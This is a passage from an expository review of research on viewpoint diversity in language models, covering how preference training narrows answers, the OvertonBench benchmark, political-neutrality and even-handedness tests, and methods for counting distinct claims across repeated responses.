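Raters will often find two replies about equally good. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the rewards are equal, training leaves the two replies in the same proportion as before. Suppose raters like expansion and weekend-only street closures equally, but the reference model proposes expansion 99 times as often. The trained model will do the same, whatever the value of β. So even perfectly fair scores would not bring a rare but reasonable position to users' attention.

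Raters are not neutral between common and rare, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues express the bias as an extra term in the reward:

*r*(*y*) = true quality + α ln π_ref(*y*) + noise

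Here π_ref is the base model, which gives high probability to typical text, and α measures how much raters like typical text for its own sake. The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

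Putting this reward into the policy formula raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, so if the base model splits 60/40 between two equally good replies, the trained model gives the more common one about 94% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole response. Still, any positive α makes the more common reply even more common. If raters share a preference for replies that agree with them, training would amplify it in the same way.

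Collecting more comparisons won't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can have this bias. Replacing people with AI raters may not help much either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that LLM judges (models that score other models' output) prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training (all the training after the base model) makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

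Theorists disagree about which part of the training objective causes collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as the only thing holding collapse back. GX-Chen and colleagues think the cause is the target that the reward, penalty and reference model define together, so a chatbot that collapses has learned exactly what its developers specified.

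The disagreement is smaller than it looks because all of them use nearly the same formula, in which the reward pushes the chatbot towards one answer and the penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues object that a single number, β, controls both how much variety survives and how closely the chatbot must imitate the reference model. That is a good reason to control the two separately, as some of the remedies do, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty would help.

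*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference policy could give. This is consistent with the narrowing described above, because that probability can be tiny. A resident who asks once almost certainly won't see an answer that appears once in a million replies.

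### Models before and after alignment

If the theory is roughly right, chatbots should match the spread of human opinion less well than the base models they came from. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in 2024. They expected base models to do fairly well because they learn to produce each continuation about as often as it appears in their training text, so a view that many internet users express should come up often. Preference training does not teach models to match these frequencies.

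Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with people's on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. They measured the difference using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the survey questions, with Americans as the reference population, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The other pairs moved in the same direction, except that GPT-3's distance on the personality test fell from 0.60 to 0.44. However, they could not confirm that the two OpenAI models were a true before-and-after pair.

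These results fit the theory, although each comparison measures the combined effect of everything developers did to the base model. The multiple-choice format can also make a chatbot look narrower than it would in conversation, because one that would normally explain both sides has to pick a letter and may pick the same one every time.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) looked at free-text replies instead. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B the 434 questions in ConflictingQA, a set of short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, and took five replies to each. The chat model's replies were more alike. Two replies to the same question had an average vocabulary overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But the chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long, and when GPT-4 sorted the replies by stance, it labeled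 most of the base model's as "yes" or "no" and most of the chat model's as "both".

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions from online forums, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of its content the chat reply covered. The content the chat model left out was mostly unhelpful, such as irrelevant text. The researchers concluded that alignment had moved variety from across replies to within each reply, which somewhat reduced distributional pluralism and somewhat increased Overton pluralism. The three-camp pool of raters, where the balanced reply wins, would lead to this outcome.

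This is a strong reply to the claim that alignment simply destroys viewpoints, but GPT-4 is also an aligned model and might rate an unfamiliar argument as unhelpful. A reply can be labeled "both" even if it gives only a slogan for each side, and many disputes have more than two sides. Lake and colleagues' own figures also suggest that the trade does not always happen. On ConflictingQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike, with an overlap of 0.45.

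### The Artificial Hivemind

Much of the recent concern about collapse comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 50 replies per request from each. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Near-identical texts have a similarity close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

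Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In their current text, Jiang and colleagues accept that the unrelated replies are not a matched baseline.

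The metaphors themselves do not seem diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label replies from 43 of the original models to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% of the replies used a river. But nobody has collected people's answers to the same request, and people might repeat one another nearly as much, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

*Artificial Hivemind* is weaker evidence about contested questions than its fame suggests. Most of its prompts are requests for creative writing. It also doesn't compare any chatbot with its base model, so it can't show that preference training caused the similarity in answers, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

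Their work on reward models is more directly relevant. They collected 25 human judgments on each of many replies and pairs of replies, then compared these with scores from several models, including six leading reward models. The scores tracked people's average ratings noticeably less well when raters disagreed or the replies were of similar quality. Reward models thus tend to score replies differently even when people like them about equally, and a low β turns even a small spurious difference into a large one.

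### What the dispute leaves standing

Newer models show the same pattern of repeated single answers as earlier ones, and neither Lake and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues overturn the earlier finding. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 questions from an American survey about economics. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and an LLM judge matched each answer to one of the survey's four options. This avoids forcing a chatbot to pick a letter.

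The base models came closer to the human distribution than the post-trained models did in every comparison. One measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. It averaged 0.274 for the Olmo 32B base model and 0.427 for its post-trained version. For Qwen, the figures were 0.263 and 0.458. Even when sampled at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, the post-trained models were 8 to 14 times as repetitive in their wording as the base models.

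However, the base models were not especially accurate. Spreading answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.271, slightly better than the Olmo 32B base model. But on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors, base models beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons, so they had learned something about opinion beyond how to vary their answers. They also preserved the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans better than the post-trained models did. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them, which looks like stereotyping.

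Grief-Albert and colleagues did not separate preference training from the rest of post-training, so its share of the narrowing is less certain. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that did separate the stages and found that imitating sample answers preserved diversity while DPO reduced it. For 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the replies after alignment had the same meaning. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so users should often want just one meaning there. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that imitating sample answers can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

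Post-training can also expand the range of tasks a small model can solve. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that, on tasks involving software tools, post-training helped models of 3 to 4 billion parameters solve tasks that their base versions never solved, mainly by teaching them basics such as how to format a request to a tool. But among the largest models tested, the base versions often solved more of the tasks at least once than the post-trained versions did, given enough attempts. These tasks have checkable solutions, so the results are limited evidence about disputed values, but they suggest that findings from Llama 2 7B may not carry over to larger models.

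Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The post-trained versions of Qwen and Olmo 32B did better than their base models, while the two 7B versions performed about equally. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no available base version, did best, with an average distance of 0.142. Post-training had made the two larger open models worse at producing the spread of opinion but better at describing it, so at least some of the missing answers were still in the models.

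## Measuring how many viewpoints a single response represents

A model that can describe the spread of opinion on a question could, in principle, include all of it in one response, as Overton pluralism requires. To check this, researchers need a list of the viewpoints the response should include and a way to decide which of them it contains.

### Coverage and validity

Let *H* be the reference set, meaning the viewpoints that people support or consider defensible, and let *M* be the set of viewpoints in the model's response. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

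coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

The bars stand for the number of viewpoints in a set, and *M* ∩ *H* contains the viewpoints in both *M* and *H*. Coverage is the share of the reference set that the response includes. Validity is the share of the response's viewpoints that belong to the reference set.

Suppose the reference set for car-free streets contains three positions: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and current access. A response that argues only for broad expansion has a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1. A response that sets out all three positions scores 1 on both measures. If the model then adds seven positions that no resident holds, coverage stays at 1 but validity falls to 3/10. A model scored only on coverage can therefore do well by listing every position it can think of, leaving the resident to work out which three are serious.

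Both measures also depend on how researchers count viewpoints. A response might word the clean-air argument in four ways and add one unsupported position. Its validity is 4/5 if each wording counts separately and 1/2 if the four are merged. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models against a coverage score. They limit the effect of rewording by letting each reference viewpoint match only one generated viewpoint, so several rewordings cannot all match the same one.

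Errors in the reference set are harder to fix. If nobody who helped build the set held a certain reasonable position, a model's validity score drops when it mentions that position and is unaffected when it leaves it out.

### How OvertonBench works

Earlier tests of Overton pluralism mostly used software to check whether a response implied values from a fixed list, or asked judges which of two responses seemed more pluralistic. In OvertonBench, the benchmark from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the people who hold a view instead decide whether a response represents it. Poole-Dayan had first tried the software method, but it failed on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims.

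The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall on perceived political bias. The other 45 come from the PRISM dataset and are mostly about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age.

The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant received three questions at random and did the following for each one:

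1. She wrote her own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. She read responses from eight models and rated how well each represented her perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. She voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

This produced 28,992 ratings, with about 60 people answering each question.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for mapping opinions, groups people who voted alike into clusters, and each cluster counts as one viewpoint. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters separately for each question. A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that cluster rate the response at least 4 on average. The response's coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

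One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and participants' votes formed six clusters. About 61% of participants were in a cluster whose members wanted stricter laws, and about 5% were in one whose members accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. A response that covers only these two viewpoints has an unweighted coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weight each cluster by its share of participants, which gives the same response a coverage of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

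### What the models scored

The eight models date from late 2024 and early 2025. The table shows their scores, adjusted for question difficulty, alongside some hypothetical reference points.

| | Unweighted | Weighted by cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint covered per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (if it is the largest) |
| Gemma 3 27B, the lowest-scoring model | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
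| DeepSeek V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

On average, a model covered more than twice as many viewpoints as it would have by satisfying just one cluster per question. By the weighted measure, though, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical model that always satisfied the largest cluster and no others. The other seven must often have failed to satisfy the largest cluster.

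In the pooled row, a viewpoint counts as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The gap between 0.39 and 0.687 shows that different models satisfied different people. A single response might still not satisfy them all, because people might feel less well represented by a reply that merged all eight models' answers.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini came first with 0.358 and DeepSeek V3 came last with 0.219. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492, and o4-mini was significantly below average. A developer choosing a model for a city's website would learn little from the overall ranking.

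None of the reference points shows what a carefully written overview would score, so the theoretical maximum of 1 may be unattainable. Some researchers compare models with people instead. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes work by Majer and colleagues, who compared the perspectives in models' book reviews with those in an equally large sample of human reviews. It also describes PluralEval, which takes its reference viewpoints from real online discussions.

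### Small clusters and a high threshold

The clusters reflect real differences of opinion. Participants in clusters of more than one person agreed with 85% of each other's statements, compared with 49% of statements from outside their cluster. But neighboring clusters overlap. The silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated and has a maximum of 1, averaged only 0.38.

Many clusters are also tiny, because the algorithm could create clusters of one person. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the published scores imply that 50 of the 61 participants were in two clusters and that each of the other 11 clusters contained one person. Three models satisfied only the two larger clusters, which gave them an unweighted coverage of 2/13, or 0.15. The unweighted score follows the principle that every reasonable view counts equally, but here it mostly measures how 11 individuals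 happened to rate the replies. The weighted score of 0.82 describes those three models much better.

The threshold can also make the benchmark rank a partisan answer above a balanced one, even though the balanced one is closer to what Overton pluralism means. If six clusters all give a balanced overview of gun policy a 3 because it includes their view alongside five others, the overview's coverage is zero. A one-sided reply that gets a 5 from one cluster and a 1 from the rest has a coverage of 0.17. This may have happened with the real gun-control responses, since o4-mini got most of its weighted score from the majority who wanted stricter laws.

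Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0 and found that the top three models stayed the same. The full ranking was less stable. For the unweighted scores, its typical Kendall correlation with the ranking at 4.0 was 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. They did not test a threshold of 3, which would give credit to the balanced overview.

The reference set is also narrower than the Overton window that Sorensen and colleagues described, because everyone in the study lived in the United States, and people elsewhere would presumably divide differently over gun control. It is looser in another way, because OvertonBench leaves out the second poll they suggested, so a view held by one participant automatically enters the window. This matters for questions such as "Are there aliens?", which people can answer sincerely without any evidence.

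OvertonBench measures coverage and has no separate score for validity. Participants might give a padded response lower ratings because the padding makes their view harder to find, but the formula does not penalize the padding itself.

### An LLM judge in place of participants

Repeating the study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. For each prediction, they gave it what the participant had written and the participant's ratings of the other seven models' responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging those seven ratings.

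The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the OvertonScores from people and those from the judge, but this figure overstates how closely they agree. It is an average over eight tests, each of which replaced the human ratings for one model and kept them for the other seven, so most of each ranking could hardly change. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores, which the paper also lists, gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge placed first and people placed seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

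Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend the judge only for narrowing the candidates before a human study. This is fairly reasonable, since three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four. They also used it to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest of all 11 models. If the judge is roughly right, coverage was not clearly improving by late 2025. All of these models have since been superseded.

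### Neutrality and equal approval

AI developers have mostly tested for political neutrality, which differs from pluralism because a model can seem neutral by giving a vague answer that represents hardly anyone. In Model Slant, people compared pairs of responses and judged their political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and OvertonScore for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies shared. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted, mostly towards the Democrats.

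The researchers suggest a possible trade-off, because a response that includes several views may look biased next to a bland one. But if the two measures were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. The threshold could also explain the correlation, because a slanted reply satisfies the people it sides with, while a bland one may satisfy nobody.

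Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines neutrality in a way that is closer to pluralism. He argues that a neutral AI can change people's minds, because one that never did would have to hide good arguments and important facts. Under his definition, **maximum equal approval**, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that the same percentage of people on every side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible.

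*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality using the two sides' approval scores for a response, *s*₁ and *s*₂. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Using the frontier prevents a vague answer from being chosen as best just because both sides score it equally. Suppose a reply that says almost nothing about car-free streets gets 0.50 from both supporters and opponents, while a reply that argues both cases well gets 0.70 from supporters and 0.68 from opponents. The vague reply has no gap between its scores, but it is not on the frontier because both sides scored the other reply higher.

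Stray and colleagues tested the definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive policy issues, such as abortion and school vouchers. They based 200 prompts on real Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected default responses from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They also had GPT 5.4 write a reply for each side and a balanced reply, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated their approval of one response. Scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), and 0.75 corresponds to "agree".

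| Response | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side approved of it only slightly less than a reply that took their own side. This is good evidence against the worry that people will only accept an AI that agrees with them. Equal approval alone is not enough, though. Grok's default replies got nearly equal scores from both sides but reached the frontier on only one issue in 20.

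Balanced replies were less well received on some issues. On abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced reply 26 points less than the reply on their side. On shifting police funding to social services, the gap for liberals was 14 points. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Models also got lower approval when the prompt was emotionally or politically charged.

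Maximum equal approval has an advantage over OvertonScore in that it reflects the drawbacks of adding a viewpoint. Stray and colleagues say that OvertonScore always improves as a response includes more perspectives, although readers may dislike a longer reply or one that includes their opponents' views. That is true of coverage in the abstract, but in OvertonBench itself, an added viewpoint could lower a cluster's rating below 4.

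The disadvantage is that the study divided each issue into only two sides. Residents who want exemptions would be grouped with either the supporters or the opponents of car-free streets, so a reply could score well without mentioning exemptions. To handle more sides, Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently large group with similar views. They describe this as representing people rather than ideas, so a well-reasoned position with few supporters could still be left out.

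People can also approve of a response that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values. They hypothesize that partisans will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push responses towards accuracy, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an automated test of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, acting as the judge, scores each response from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looks for five faults:

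- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The fourth fault, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, is the closest to a failure of Overton pluralism. It was among the three most common faults. The two GPT-5 models tested scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of the quality of political answers.

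Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with paired prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported by evidence. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison was not quite equal, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while Gemini and GPT-5 did not.

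Even-handedness in this sense is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism, because it requires a model to argue equally well for whichever side the user requests. A model can do that without mentioning the other side. Anthropic measured how often models acknowledged opposing views separately, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its responses. Llama 4 Maverick, the least even-handed model, did so in 31%, which was more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most even-handed. When a user requests a one-sided essay, a model that leaves out the other side is often just following instructions, so a low figure is not necessarily a fault.

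Stray and colleagues criticize developers' tests for being proprietary, for looking only at liberal and conservative slant in the United States, and for not using human raters. The narrow focus on slant matters because, in their own data, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. Calling the tests proprietary is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and its instructions for the judge. Anthropic also reports that human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time. But high agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

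In a larger test from November 2026, the results varied with the choice of judge. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as favoring one side. When three judges from different developers graded the same pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The same topics scored worst with each judge. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and the imbalance favored the same side in all 11 models.

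Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model to argue for a position, argue against it and write about it neutrally, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. Differences related to language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as differences between models. But 88% of all the variation was between texts with the same model, language and topic, and it came mainly from how the request was worded. So a developer who tests one English wording of each question learns little about how even-handed the model will be for other users.

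### Whose viewpoints researchers have measured

The table breaks down the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey by the people each study used as a reference.

| | A population as a whole | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The four Overton entries include OvertonBench and PluralEval. None measured coverage separately for different countries or subgroups, so they can't show whether a model represents, for example, most of the views held by young people but few of those held by old people. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the zero counts apply only to the papers that met their criteria. Only one person coded each paper.

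One proposal is to put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect viewpoints from each, and record which ones each group considers relevant or defensible. Researchers could then calculate coverage and validity for every group and see where the groups' reference sets overlap. This would take many more participants than OvertonBench had. It had about 60 people per question, so dividing them into three equal groups would leave only 20 to define each group's reference set.

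## Measuring the spread of answers across repeated responses

In OvertonBench, participants rated one response from each model. That response might argue only for more car-free streets, but the same model may argue for exemptions the next time a resident asks. Researchers have to collect many responses to measure how they differ. Some researchers count distinct claims, some check answers against a list of valid ones, and some compare a model's answers with people's. With any of these methods, a model can get credit for useless variety, such as new wording or new mistakes.

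### Counting distinct claims

Suppose a model's replies about car-free streets contain ten claims. Seven of them amount to "closing streets cuts pollution", and the other three each make a separate point. The replies contain four distinct meanings, but a count of four hides how dominant the first one is. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species, also takes account of how common each meaning is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims with meaning *i*, then

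*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

*D* is the exponential of the entropy, the formula that Hodel and West applied to the weights of models in a group. If four meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and *D* is about 2.6, so the claims are as varied as 2.6 equally common meanings would be. If the four meanings were equally common, *D* would be 4. Doubling the number of equally common meanings doubles *D*, which makes it easier to interpret than the entropy.

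Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this measure to compare language models with each other and with web search. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics ranged from universal basic income and nuclear weapons to the Falklands War and K-pop. The procedure had four steps:

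1. They put each topic to each model in 200 wordings based on real users' requests, such as a request for an essay.
2. Llama 3.1 70B split the responses into single claims.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compared each claim with the six most similar earlier claims. It grouped two claims only if each followed from the other.
4. They calculated *D* for each model and topic.

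They ran every model with and without passages from web pages in its prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses and about 70 million claims.

Samples of the same size can make a varied model look less varied than it is, because more of its rare claims will be missing. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and they estimate how complete a sample is from the species they have seen only once or twice. If a sample has *n* claims, *f*₁ meanings that occur once and *f*₂ that occur twice, then

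completeness = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

In the ten-claim example, three meanings occur once and none occurs twice, so completeness is 0.7. This means that roughly three in ten further claims would have a meaning not yet seen. Wright and colleagues cut every model's sample down to the completeness of the least complete one before comparing scores.

### Newer models, larger models and web search

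Claim diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. This is good evidence that models are not steadily becoming more uniform, at least in the facts and arguments they mention.

GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) both reverse the comparison without recalculating the percentage, and report that chatbots are at least 18.7% less diverse than search. GPT-5's score is 15.7% lower than the search score. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search results was often less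 complete than the models' samples and the researchers could not correct for that.

The comparison between 200 chatbot replies and 40 web pages indicates what a population would encounter if many people each asked in their own way. Hardly anyone reads all the replies or all the pages, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether one resident would learn more from the first search result than from one reply.

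Adding web passages to the prompt raised the models' average score by about 657 points, from a baseline of about 940. The gain was larger for topics from countries with more varied search results, such as the United States. For five of the eight countries where Wright and colleagues could make the comparison, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. Surprisingly, small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, while large models scored about 186 points lower.

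### Paraphrases, mistakes and one-sided facts

Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and therefore repeat themselves. Small models may also make more mistakes. The researchers did not check whether claims were true, so a unique false claim counts as a new meaning. The study can't separate these explanations, so the advantage of small models is not yet a reason to prefer them.

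Paraphrases can also raise the score when the procedure fails to group them and counts each as an extra meaning. An LLM judge checked the claims left ungrouped and found that about 14% belonged in an existing group. If such errors are about equally common for all models, they inflate every score without changing the ranking much.

Average similarity between embeddings, the measure behind *Artificial Hivemind*, has the opposite fault, because it can score contradictory answers as nearly identical. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it. Two replies to a contested question may differ mainly in that one word. When the researchers applied average similarity to their own responses, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the differences between small and large models.

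Embedding measures can also rise when the ideas barely change. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, first plainly and then with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The instruction raised one embedding measure of variety within each model's replies by 66%. But when Claude Fable 5 sorted the replies by core idea, the Hill-Shannon number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance.

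Ideas are harder to count when a reply contains several. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 metaphors among 750 replies to a plain request for a metaphor about time, but 132 of those replies offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the replies that chose one, the effective number was 1.9. Replies that offer several should count when measuring Overton pluralism, because they are a success by that standard, but a researcher who wants to know whether different users get different answers should leave them out.

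The most serious limitation of *D* for contested questions is that it measures variety in claims rather than in viewpoints. A model could list fifty separate harms of exhaust fumes, all of them reasons to close streets to cars, and get a high score without mentioning an opposing view. Some of Wright and colleagues' topics are contested, but *D* doesn't measure which side the claims support.

### Coverage of valid answers

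Researchers can avoid counting mistakes as diversity if they have a list of valid answers. Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia's lists of notable people in their study of accessible diversity, which ordinary prompting brings out, and latent diversity, which takes deliberate probing. They asked models for well-known people in six professions, including chemists, poets and women philosophers. For each profession they used six requests, such as a short biography, a poem or just a name. They collected 100 replies from each model to each of the 36 prompts. GPT-4o identified the person in each reply and judged whether anyone missing from the lists was a valid answer.

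The ten models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 3 8B. In ten ordinary replies to the same prompt, the average number of distinct valid names ranged from 1.9 for Gemini 3 Flash to 4.0 for Qwen 2.5 3B. When asked 100 times for an article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 Scout wrote about Stephen Hawking every time.

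Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on each list. These percentages depend heavily on the list's length. The models named 121 of the 4,983 composers (2%) and 77 of the 316 women philosophers (24%). A chatbot doesn't need to cover thousands of composers, so Kirsten and colleagues set no universal threshold for enough coverage, which they think should depend on the purpose. Their example of a failure is a group of students who each ask for an essay on a famous physicist and all receive one on Einstein.

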